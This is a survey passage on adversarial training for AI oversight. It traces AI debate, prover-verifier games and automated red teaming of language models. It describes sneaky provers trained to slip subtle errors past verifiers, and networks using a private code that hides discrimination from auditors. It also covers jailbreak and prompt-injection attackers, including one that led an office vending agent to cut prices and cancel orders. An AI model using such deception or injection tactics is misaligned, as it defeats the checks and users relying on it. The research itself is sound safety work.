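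In 2001, Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein asked what rules a listener should follow when there is time for only a few arguments. They found that the best rule may give the same counter-argument more or less weight depending on which argument it answers.

Researchers running AI debates have made little visible use of this work. The 2026 training paper by Kenton and colleagues cites no economics. It also cites none of the later complexity theory of debate, even though co-author Jonah Brown-Cohen led much of that work, so the lack of citations doesn't show ignorance. Theorists have made most of the connections between the two fields. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) discusses the 2018 proposal as related work, and *Emergent Alignment via Competition* extends that proposal to many AI systems that compete to influence a user and may share some goals.

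### Lineage

The experiments with judges grew out of the 2018 proposal. Khan and colleagues credit it as their inspiration but note that their version works differently. Some of the same people also worked on several of these studies: Samuel Bowman co-wrote the two 2022 studies that found no benefit, the 2023 study that found one, and Khan's paper. Irving, Christiano and Barnes commented on a draft of the 2023 study. The training experiments also took self-play from the proposal, but they have taken little from the proofs beyond the general idea of a weak judge and two strong opponents.

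Multi-agent debate is a separate method from the 2018 one, despite the shared name. It has no judge and no opposed rewards, so it is not a renaming or rediscovery of the earlier idea, whether or not Du's group took the word "debate" from there. It most closely resembles majority voting.

Economists analysed rival parties arguing before a less informed judge some 30 years before AI researchers did. The 2018 proposal was probably an independent rediscovery, since Irving traces it to amplification and AlphaGo. Milgrom and Roberts's argument also gave a reason to expect different results when evidence is hidden than when it is visible, a distinction that debate researchers worked out largely by experiment. Since 2025, theorists have begun to bring the two literatures together.

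## Prover-verifier games: one idea in several literatures

In debate, two systems argue before a judge, who may be a person. In a prover-verifier game, only one system argues, and the judge is a second model that learns during the game. The prover tries to convince the verifier of an answer, and the verifier tries to accept only correct answers. If training goes well, the prover's answers become easy for a weaker system to check and the verifier becomes hard to fool. Since 2016, researchers working on text classification, image classification, complexity theory and language models have built games of roughly this form.

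### Why the verifier should move first

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, gave the game its name. The prover looks at a yes-or-no question *x* and sends a message *z*. The verifier, which has less computing power or sees less of the input, then outputs a probability for each answer. Their losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_v=\mathbb{E}[-\log p_v(y\mid x,z)],\qquad \mathcal{L}_p=\mathbb{E}[-\log p_v(1\mid x,z)]$$

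where *y* is the true answer and 1 stands for "yes". The verifier does well by giving the true answer a high probability, while the prover always argues for "yes". The two therefore cooperate when the answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no".

Anil and colleagues wanted the game to end in a protocol that, like an interactive proof, is complete and sound. Completeness means that some prover can always convince the verifier that the answer is "yes" when it is, and soundness means that no prover can do so when it isn't. Whether the game reaches such a protocol depends on which player commits to a strategy first.

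A simplified version of their test problem shows why. A courier firm's program claims that the firm has delivered a parcel, which is true half the time. If the parcel was delivered, the program can show the customer's signature, which it can't forge. Otherwise it can show nothing. The verifier checks only whether there is a signature, and can give "delivered" any probability from 1% to 99%.

If the verifier moves first, it can commit to 99% with a signature and 1% without one. The program's best reply is to show every signature it has, and the verifier then favours the right answer every time. If the program moves first, it has to consider what the verifier will learn from its habits:

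| The program's habit | Its loss if it delivered | Its loss if it didn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show every signature | 0.01 | 4.61 | 2.31 |
| Never show a signature | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the program is honest, the verifier learns that a missing signature means a missing parcel, so the program incurs a large loss on every undelivered parcel. Its loss is much smaller if it never shows signatures, because the verifier then stays at 50%. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of spreading so much noise that people can't tell what is true.

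If both sides commit at the same time, the honest protocol is an equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the program never shows signatures and the verifier ignores them, because neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. A verifier that knows the question before it chooses its strategy can just output the right answer without learning to check anything. Anil and colleagues went through all eight possible orders and found that every equilibrium gives a complete and sound protocol only in the two where the verifier commits first and learns the question later.

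Computing a verifier-first equilibrium takes a lot of computation, so in practice Anil and colleagues trained the two networks in alternation. For the one-bit problem, they proved that ordinary gradient descent with simultaneous moves finds the honest protocol, provided that the prover starts by sending every message some of the time. The verifier learns that a signature is reliable, so the program gains by showing more signatures, and a missing signature becomes evidence against delivery. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, whom Anil and colleagues don't cite, each described this effect in 1981 for sellers who can prove the quality of their goods and buyers who take silence as a sign of poor quality.

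They also tried a harder task, in which the verifier had to find the colour of a small plus sign in a picture but could see only part of the picture at a time. The prover learned to send the location of the plus. When there was no plus of the right colour, it sent the location of the most similar patch, and the verifier rejected it.

High accuracy in training might only mean that the verifier had learned to recognise some habit of its prover. The group therefore froze the verifier and tried to fool it, either by training the prover further or by optimising the messages directly. This was adaptive evaluation, though the group didn't call it that. The verifier still rejected almost every false claim. A second verifier had trained with a prover that always argued for the truth, so it had never needed to check anything, and it accepted every false claim.

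### Helpful and sneaky provers

Three years later, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They started from a side effect of ordinary training, in which a model rewarded only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems became more accurate but wrote worse solutions. The model began solving each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. The team uses "legibility" to mean how easily someone can check a solution.

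As a remedy, they trained a small verifier and a large prover in rounds. In the main experiments, training the verifier took about a thousandth of the computation used to train the prover. The team added 100,000 problems written by ChatGPT to a standard set, then gave half to the prover and half to the verifier.

Each round starts with a fresh verifier, which learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. A fresh copy of the prover then trains against it by reinforcement learning. For each problem, a prompt assigns the prover a helpful or sneaky role. The prover should convince the verifier in both roles, but its solution should be correct in the helpful role and include a subtle flaw that changes the answer in the sneaky role.

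The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for that problem. Suppose that the same four solutions come up in each role:

| Score relative to average | Correct? | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | yes | 3 | −3 |
| +1 | no | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | yes | −1 | −1 |
| −3 | no | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets no more reward for a correct but unconvincing solution than for a wrong one. Training went less well when the team instead put correctness ahead of persuasion.

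Only old solutions carry over between rounds. The verifier trains on an equal mixture of solutions from the original model and the provers of all earlier rounds. Fictitious play and the hall of fame had long used the same remedy of keeping old opponents, but Kirchner and colleagues cite neither.

The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, and the flaws in those solutions became subtler. In an early round, it answered a question about lemonade with paragraphs about the seller's family. In a later round, it calculated the cost of painting three rooms in careful steps but divided 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it included four gallons of paint instead of three.

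Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. The team had not tuned the settings for these sizes, so the limits on verifier size are rough.

### What the human checkers found

The helpful prover became more accurate with each round but never matched the model trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60% for the prover and 80% for the other model. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

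In the main test with people, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements of whether solutions were correct, again with 45 seconds for each. They became faster and more accurate over the rounds of training. By the end, they could check the helpful prover's solutions as well as those of the original model, which was much less accurate. The method therefore kept solutions as legible as the original model's, whereas ordinary training had made them much less legible. It is encouraging that training against a small model helped people at all, since no person took part in it.

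Kirchner and colleagues also claim that people found the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to judge, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month. The researchers warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

The accuracy loss is also hard to interpret, because the team could have stopped the ordinary training early, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow, and they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop. Training also required a known answer to every problem. People have less need for checkable solutions when they already know the answers, so the method's usefulness depends on whether legibility carries over to problems without an answer key, which the study did not test.

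### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the loss by having one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and a second rewrite the solution for a reader. Kim and Lee built this system in 2026. They first train a solver for accuracy alone and then freeze it. A translator learns to turn each solution into a form that a small verifier can check. A sneaky translator argues for a wrong answer, and is given the right one so that it can avoid it.

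The faithful translator must keep the solver's answer even if it is wrong. Kim and Lee proved that when the verifier moves first, the equilibria of their game are exactly the cases in which the translator keeps every answer and the verifier accepts the correct ones and rejects the rest.

They tested the method with small, older models on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
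| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for accuracy | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the accuracy loss nearly disappeared. The design nearly guarantees this, because it rewards the translator for copying the answer. The comparison with the ordinary game probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the ordinary prover had to write its proof without solving the problem first. Kim and Lee say this may have caused part of its accuracy loss.

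It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check. The sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful one wrote shorter and more structured solutions. But Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, and such tests were the main evidence for legibility in 2024. A faithful translation also does not have to describe how the solver reached its answer, as long as it ends with the same answer.

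### Choosing the words that justify a prediction

A similar game had already appeared in research on text. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, wanted a model to show which words its prediction was based on. One network, the generator, selects a few words from a review. Another, the encoder, sees only those words and predicts the reviewer's rating. They train together to lower

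$$\lVert \text{enc}(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{x})-\mathbf{y}\rVert^2+\lambda_1\lVert\mathbf{z}\rVert+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

where **x** is the review, **y** is the true rating, and *z*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the generator selects word *t* and 0 if it doesn't. The first term is the error in the predicted rating. The second penalises long selections and the third penalises scattered ones. The selected words are called a rationale. On beer reviews, 96% of the words selected to explain the rating for appearance came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for an earlier neural method.

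Because these two networks have no opponent, the rationale can be meaningless. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with photographs of boats and islands, all of which contain both sea and sky. If the selector always shows a patch of sea for a boat and a patch of sky for an island, the classifier will be right every time, even though the patches contain no information about boats or islands. The two networks have developed a private code, and the classifier relies on the selector to follow it, much as the verifier trained without a lying prover accepted the prover's messages without checking them.

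In 2019 two papers added adversaries. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the adversary tries to make the prediction from the words left out, so the selector has to include everything useful. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* has players select words in support of each possible label, whether or not it is the true one, much like Anil's prover, which argues for "yes" whatever the truth. The private code becomes useless if an opponent can also use it to argue for the wrong label.

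*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) argued that limiting the classifier to a few selected words does not by itself make a model interpretable, since the classifier and the network that selects the words may still exchange messages that people can't notice.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Wäldchen and colleagues combined these games with ideas from interactive proofs. Merlin selects part of an image to help the classifier, Arthur, identify it correctly, while Morgana selects part of it to make him misclassify it. Arthur doesn't know who chose the part he sees, and he may answer "Don't know". Suppose Merlin shows Arthur sea to signal a boat. Morgana can then show him the sea from an image of an island, so Arthur learns not to treat sea as evidence of a boat, and Merlin has to show him part of the boat instead.

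They also proved how informative Merlin's selections must be. Let *Q* be the average chance that another image containing the selected part belongs to the same class. Then

$$Q\ge 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1-\epsilon_c+\kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}$$

Here ε<sub>c</sub> is how often Arthur fails with Merlin's help, and ε<sub>s</sub> is how often Morgana fools him, each measured on the class where it is higher. *B* is the ratio of the class sizes, and α compares Morgana's skill at finding usable parts with Merlin's. κ is large when parts that are spread thinly over one class are concentrated in a few images of the other, because Morgana then has few chances to exploit them.

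Suppose the classes are equal in size, Morgana is as skilled as Merlin, and the two error rates are 5% and 2%. Then *Q* is guaranteed to be at least 93% if κ is 1, but only at least 78% if κ is 10. Researchers can measure both error rates on test data, but Wäldchen and colleagues could not determine κ for real datasets and had to assume it was small.

In their most informative experiment, they trained a classifier on census data to accept only men, while penalising Merlin for revealing a person's sex. He could show Arthur one fact about each person. Without Morgana, he learned to show education for men and working hours for women, which hid the discrimination. When Morgana was added, Merlin went back to showing sex despite the same penalty, so the discrimination was visible again. A heavier penalty made him stop, but accuracy then fell to 45%, about what guessing would achieve. The team had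 first removed marital status and family relationship from the data. Otherwise, Merlin could have used them as substitutes for sex, and an auditor would have had to recognise the substitution.

### Models that prove their own answers

All these verifiers learn from examples, so nobody can be sure how they will respond to an unfamiliar trick. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a fixed verifier that people wrote and proved sound. Only the prover learns. It gives an answer and then responds to the verifier's queries about it.

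Amit and colleagues trained a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that its answer is correct. For 30 and 42, the answer is 6. A program can check that 6 divides both, and a prover can show that no larger number does by giving the equation 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 also divides the left side, so it must divide 6.

The model may still fail to convince the verifier, even when its answer is right. If it convinces the verifier on 95% of questions and the verifier accepts a wrong answer at most 1% of the time, the model must be right on at least 94%. More usefully, a person with a single question can tell whether to trust that answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats this as the main difference between the methods, since prover-verifier games have mostly been used to train models, while a self-proving model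 has its answer checked each time someone uses it. But someone has to know how to write a sound verifier, which is possible for arithmetic but not for most questions people ask a chatbot.

Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train the prover. It can imitate records of successful proofs, or it can try its own proofs and receive a reward when the verifier accepts one. They write that a widely used method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, "implements" their second one. The two are similar, but Amit and colleagues offer no evidence that the developers of the widely used method took the idea from them. Kirchner and colleagues cite work from March 2024 that trained language models on whether their answers were correct. The paper on self-proving models came out two months later.

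### Several protocols in one framework

*Neural Interactive Proofs*, by Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day, puts debate, Anil's game and Merlin-Arthur classifiers into one framework and adds new protocols with longer conversations.

| Protocol | Provers | Messages | Class of questions it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anil's game | one | one | NP |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | two, opposed | one from each | MA, which is NP with coin tosses |
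| Debate | two, opposed | many | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | one | many | PSPACE |
| The same with two provers | two, unable to confer | many | NEXP |

The last two also have zero-knowledge versions, which aim to teach the verifier nothing except the answer. A company might want this to stop customers from copying its model. Hammond and Adam-Day also showed that equilibria in Anil's game are guaranteed to match valid proofs only under restrictions, such as a prover that never randomises.

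They compared the protocols on two tasks. In the first, the verifier had to tell whether two networks of points and lines had the same structure. Only the single-prover conversation helped the verifier, but the task favours that protocol because the verifier can simply pick a point in one network and ask the prover for its match in the other.

The second task was to check Python programs, some of which contained a small bug. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every protocol beat a verifier trained alone, and the two new conversational ones did best, with gains of about 11%. But much of this advantage came from a weak baseline. Training used only the cases that the verifier had judged correctly, which made the lone verifier increasingly reluctant to accept anything. When the team replaced some of the lone verifier's guesses with the true labels, its average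 accuracy rose sharply. The change also reduced the share of programs that the verifier misjudged every time, under every protocol and especially under debate. The comparison therefore doesn't establish which protocol is best.

### A discriminator with another answer key

A verifier in training looks much like the discriminator in a GAN. Each is a classifier that learns from the output of another network, which is trained to fool it. Anil and colleagues used GANs to explain what an equilibrium is and expected advances in GAN training to help with their prover-verifier game.

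A discriminator's labels record where an image came from, while a verifier's record whether an answer is correct, whoever wrote it. If the sneaky prover accidentally solves a problem correctly, the verifier should accept the solution, but a discriminator trained to spot the sneaky prover should reject it. Another difference is that a perfect generator reduces the discriminator to guessing, whereas the verifier in a perfect prover-verifier game is always right, and people can keep using it afterward.

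A verifier can accidentally become a discriminator. The helpful prover's solutions are mostly right and the sneaky prover's are mostly wrong, so if the two write in different styles, the verifier can score well by recognising the style. Kirchner and colleagues tested for this by training a small network to tell the provers apart. It was almost perfect at this by the end of the first round but did no better than chance in the last. When the reward put correctness first, the provers' styles remained easy to distinguish, which may be why that version worked less well.

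### Lineage

Most of these papers discuss the earlier ones, so their connections are easy to trace.

| Paper | Earlier work it discusses |
|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues (2021) | interactive proofs, rationale games, debate |
| Wäldchen and colleagues (2022) | interactive proofs, rationale games, debate, Anil's game |
| Amit and colleagues (2024) | interactive proofs, debate, Anil's game, Merlin-Arthur classifiers |
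| Kirchner and colleagues (2024) | interactive proofs, debate, Anil's game, Merlin-Arthur classifiers, self-proving models |
| Kim and Lee (2026) | Anil's game, Kirchner's study |

Rationale games probably began independently of interactive proofs. In their 2016 paper, Lei and colleagues were trying to explain predictions, and they discuss other work on explanation but none on provers and verifiers. Their game had no adversary, so it was not yet the same idea. Tommi Jaakkola co-wrote that paper and the two that added adversaries in 2019, so the later games almost certainly descend from the first. Wäldchen and colleagues credit the second 2019 paper with introducing prover-verifier games for interpretable classification, two years before Anil's group coined the term.

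Anil's game was inspired by interactive proofs, according to the paper. The paper also discusses the rationale games, but only as related work, so how much it borrowed from them is uncertain. Merlin-Arthur classifiers draw on both interactive proofs and rationale games. Self-proving models have the most direct link to complexity theory, since their coauthors include Shafi Goldwasser, who helped introduce interactive proofs in 1985, and Guy Rothblum, who helped develop refereed delegation.

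Amit and colleagues call *Neural Interactive Proofs* "subsequent" to self-proving models, while Hammond and Adam-Day call the two projects concurrent. The paper by Amit's group appeared seven months earlier, but a project can start long before its paper appears. The two groups were in contact, since Hammond and Adam-Day thank Orr Paradise, one of Amit's co-authors. They also thank Anil and Kirchner.

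Kirchner's study builds on Anil's game, and Kim and Lee's builds on Kirchner's. Later papers in this line stop citing the rationale games, though those games had already dealt with cooperating networks that score well without doing the intended task. The line comes from interactive proofs. The rationale games reached a similar form independently, starting from the problem of explaining predictions, and the two lines joined in the Merlin-Arthur classifiers of 2022.

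## Red teaming: from military exercises to models that test models

A red team attacks a whole AI system much as a sneaky prover attacks a verifier. The name comes from military exercises. In 2022 researchers began training language models as attackers, and by 2025 they were training attacker and defender together, which brought back problems seen earlier in GANs, self-play and coevolution.

### From war games to chatbots

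In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for its own troops and red pieces for the enemy. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in red teaming to this game. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) traces it to NATO and US military symbols, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) traces it to the Soviet Union.

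The US military was using "red team" by the 1960s for the side that modelled Soviet behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) cites a 1964 source for the practice. In *Being “Red”*, Rosenberg treats playing the Soviet side in US Navy war games as a challenge in its own right.

Computer security took up the idea in the 1980s. Majumdar and colleagues credit the US National Security Agency, whose independent evaluators simulated attacks on classified systems and found weaknesses that the agency then had to fix. After the September 11 attacks, the Pentagon and the CIA set up red teams to challenge their own analysts' assumptions. A red team in this tradition models a particular adversary and works out what that adversary would do, whereas a penetration tester looks for any way into a computer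 system.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red teaming for AI, in which a team attacks an organisation's systems and practices, within limits that prevent lasting damage, and a "blue team" may respond. Researchers were soon provoking chatbots on purpose, though they did not always call it red teaming. A 2019 study was titled "Build it break it fix it for dialogue safety", and a 2021 collection of such attempts was called "Bot-Adversarial Dialogue". The military term caught on after 2022. Less than a year after ChatGPT came out, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

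Red teaming lost much of its older meaning as it moved into AI. A Cold War red team played one country, but a chatbot's red team usually plays anyone who might get the chatbot to give a harmful answer. Security teams tested a whole organisation, including its buildings and staff, while AI teams mostly test a model on its own. The duty to fix what a red team finds has also weakened. Majumdar and colleagues don't expect an organisation to fix every risk, but they warn that red teaming becomes a performance if there is no process for acting on the findings.

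### One model writes, another scores

Two studies from 2022 set the pattern for red teaming language models. They are now of historical interest, because the models they tested were far weaker than today's and the failure rates they found don't show how often current systems fail.

Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks written by people against models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights. They compared four types of model: a plain model, one with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, one that filtered its own candidate replies, and one trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences. The type trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as it grew, while the others showed no trend with size.

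People are expensive, however, and can think of only so many questions. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a writer model to produce the questions instead. The target model, a chatbot with 280 billion weights, replied to each one, and a classifier estimated the probability *r* that the reply was offensive. Without any special training, the writer model produced half a million questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

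Perez and colleagues then trained the writer on the classifier's scores. In simplified form, the objective was

$$\max_{p}\;(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log(1-r)\right]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

where *p* is the writer and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the same writer before this training. The first term rewards offensive replies. A reply that the classifier rates 50% likely to be offensive earns 0.69, and one it rates 99% likely earns 4.61. The second term measures how far the writer has drifted from its starting point, and α sets how much that drift costs.

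The penalty was meant to keep the writer from repeating one successful question, and it only partly worked. With α at 0.3, the writer got offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. With α at 0.4, its questions were about as effective and varied as those that paid human adversaries wrote for the 2021 collection.

Automated testing also found things that people had missed. Of the 100 phrases that Perez and colleagues listed as most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human collection. They used the same half million questions to look for privacy leaks and found 1,709 replies that repeated at least 13 consecutive words of training data.

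Finding no failures would have been only limited evidence that the target model was safe, because a classifier for hate speech does not detect misinformation and a real attacker needs to succeed only once. The target was also not trained during these experiments. Perez and colleagues suggested training it jointly with the attacking model, "similar to Generative Adversarial Networks".

### Training attacker and defender together

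*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) trained a population of attackers. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues had one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a request, harmful in half the cases and harmless in the rest, and rewrites it to mislead the defender. The defender replies, and a separate classifier judges the result.

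Suppose each part of the judgement is worth one point. The defender gets one point if its reply is harmless and loses one if it isn't. It gets another point for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses one for doing the reverse. Refusing a harmful request therefore scores 2, carrying it out scores -2, and refusing a harmless one scores 0. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, so this part of the game is zero-sum. The harmless requests matter because a defender that saw only harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

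Liu and colleagues proved that if a bare refusal scores zero, the defender gives a safe reply to every prompt at equilibrium. A defender can guarantee itself zero by always refusing, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If some prompt produced a negative score, the attacker would switch to that prompt and do better, which contradicts the equilibrium.

The theorem guarantees only that responses are safe as rated by the scoring model, and a defender that refuses everything would satisfy it too. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt, but in training the attacker has to rewrite the request it receives and earns extra rewards for doing so faithfully. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

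On WildJailbreak, a public set of disguised harmful requests, attacks on a model with 14 billion weights succeeded 74% of the time before training and 37% afterwards, compared with 51% when the same model was trained on a fixed set of attacks instead. The training helped less against one adaptive attack system, whose success rate fell only from 76% to 66%.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, objected to both the shared model and the zero-sum reward. They argued that a model that can write good attacks is itself unsafe, and that an attacker that wins whenever the defender loses can win by making the defender produce gibberish. They trained two separate models and rewarded the attacker only for making the defender answer harmful requests or deflect harmless ones. Their judge compared two replies instead of giving each a score.

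They tested this on a model with 7 billion weights, using two public test sets, WildJailbreak and HarmBench. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% |
| Trained by Liu and colleagues' method | 16.8% | 41.1% |
| Trained by Paulus and colleagues' method | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| The same, with an attacker that didn't improve | 5.1% | 16.6% |
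| The same, without averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% |

Most of the improvement did not depend on the attacker getting better. An attacker that learned only to use the right format produced almost as good a defender on HarmBench, though on WildJailbreak the learning attacker halved the remaining failures. Averaging the models' weights mattered more. During training, the attacks and replies came from running averages of each model's recent weights, which made training more stable. Paulus and colleagues credit this method to recent work on learning from preferences, though it also resembles the historical averaging that others tried on GANs in 2016.

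The method also had drawbacks. A second model, from the Llama family, went from answering 98.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests to answering 69.9%. An adaptive attack of a type excluded from the game still succeeded about a quarter of the time against each model.

In July 2026 OpenAI reported by far the largest use of the idea. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used about as much computing power to train an attacker as the company uses for reinforcement learning on one of its main models. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The attacker scores when the agent follows the planted instructions, and the defender scores when it ignores them and finishes its original task. OpenAI then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6.

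GPT-Red found more working attacks than human red teamers had in the same scenarios. It also got an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price, order a new product and cancel another customer's order. GPT-5.6 resisted attacks much better than its predecessors. In one exercise, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against it, and none of the attacks in a collection that people had written in 2025 worked. On GPT-Red's strongest attacks and in settings held back from training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks.

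These results don't show how GPT-5.6 would fare against a determined outsider with a different approach. The low figure comes from an attacker whose earlier attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on. The human attacks were written before GPT-5.6 existed, so nobody had adapted them to it.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

The attacking model that kept using one word in 2022 was an early case of a persistent problem. An attacker trained for success tends to find one attack that works and repeat it. The defender then learns to resist that one attack, and the developers may conclude that the defender is safe.

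Training the defender along with the attacker helps keep attacks varied for a while. Liu and colleagues sorted attacks by tactic and found that an attacker facing a fixed defender used a single tactic 86% of the time. When both sides learned, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. Giving the attacker a wide variety of starting requests did not prevent it from settling on one tactic when the defender was fixed.

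Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed attackers through 24 updates and measured how much a trained attacker's attempts at the same request varied, compared with an untrained attacker's. In three runs with a learning defender, attackers kept 61% to 63% of their original variety, while their success rate rose. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared learning and fixed defenders. After 12 updates, the attacker had kept 50% of its variety against the fixed defender and 89% against the learning one. The learning defender therefore delayed the loss of variety but did not prevent it.

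Tava's attackers got credit only for success, which probably explains much of this. For each request, the attacker writes 16 attempts, and training compares each attempt with the group's average. If four succeed, each success gets a credit of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A successful attempt that nearly copies an earlier one gets the same 1.73 as a completely new one. Attempts that resembled earlier successes were also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than those that resembled earlier failures, even just after the defender had been updated, so the attacker had an incentive to stay close to what had worked. Tava ran each condition only once and doesn't claim to have isolated a single cause.

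Rewarding variety is the obvious remedy, but it has proved difficult. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), standard methods for keeping a model's choice of words varied did not make its attacks more varied. This lack of variety may also explain why the defender in that study struggled with unfamiliar attacks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added a penalty for similar attacks. The attacker became slightly worse at familiar tasks and better at new ones, but its training collapsed with some settings.

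Wallace and colleagues instead varied the defenders. An attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, but one facing many defenders, each robust to different attacks, had to probe for the current defender's weaknesses. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. In a separate experiment, later versions of the attacker did better against almost every version of the defender, with little sign of the forgetting that had troubled earlier self-play programs.

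More varied attacks don't guarantee a safer defender, though. When Liu and colleagues removed each side's private reasoning before its move, the attacks became the least varied of all, but only 3.1% of HarmBench attacks succeeded against the defender, compared with 6.4% for the full method. The defender also refused slightly more harmless requests, which may account for some of the difference.

### One name for many activities

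These studies all report a success rate for attacks, but they measure it differently. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time, independently on each attempt. A team that counts single attempts reports 10%, while a team that counts a request as broken if any of eight attempts works reports 57%. With ten attempts, the figure is 65%. Tava uses both the single-attempt and eight-attempt measures, and Paulus and colleagues allow their own attacker ten attempts. The studies also differ in their targets, judges and definitions of harm.

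Critics say the name now covers too much for results to be comparable. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* calls its meaning "fuzzy", and *STAR* (2024) treats it as an umbrella term for any method that probes a system adversarially. Majumdar and colleagues add that people in the field disagree about the scope and structure of red teaming and how to assess its results. They also say the practice is too narrow, because most teams test only the model and ignore the system and people around it. Both criticisms can be right, because a broad name lets a company describe a narrow test as red teaming, and outsiders may assume it covered more.

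One reply is to keep the name but make teams say what they did. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* proposes questions for every exercise, including what the team tested, which threat it considered and what would count as success. These questions restore much of what the term lost after the Cold War. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) would return more directly to computer security by treating AI red teaming as a specialised branch of that field. It notes that some stages of a red-team exercise appear in none of the papers it considered. Majumdar and colleagues want teams to test the model and also examine the AI project at seven stages, from the decision to build it to its retirement.

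Official uses of the term vary just as much. The US government security standard NIST Special Publication 800-53 keeps the older meaning and calls for exercises that "simulate attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational information systems". A 2023 US executive order required some AI developers to share the results of their red-team safety tests with the government. It defined AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities and did not mention a particular adversary. A later administration rescinded the order, but Majumdar and colleagues still use nearly the same definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products". The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, and gives red teaming as an example.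 A company could meet any of these three AI definitions without modelling a specific attacker.

### Lineage

The term "red teaming" came to AI from military exercises by way of computer security, as people in AI openly acknowledge. The practice has more mixed origins, since researchers were already paying people to provoke chatbots before 2022, and "red teaming" was partly a new name for that work.

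Automated red teaming grew out of that work and drew on adversarial examples, which Perez and colleagues discuss as related research. Papers on the later methods cite different parts of the older literature.

| Method | Earlier work it credits |
|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues (2022) | adversarial examples, GANs |
| Liu and colleagues (2025) | game theory, Perez's study, the 2023 attacker population |
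| Paulus and colleagues (2025) | adversarial training, AlphaZero, Liu's method |
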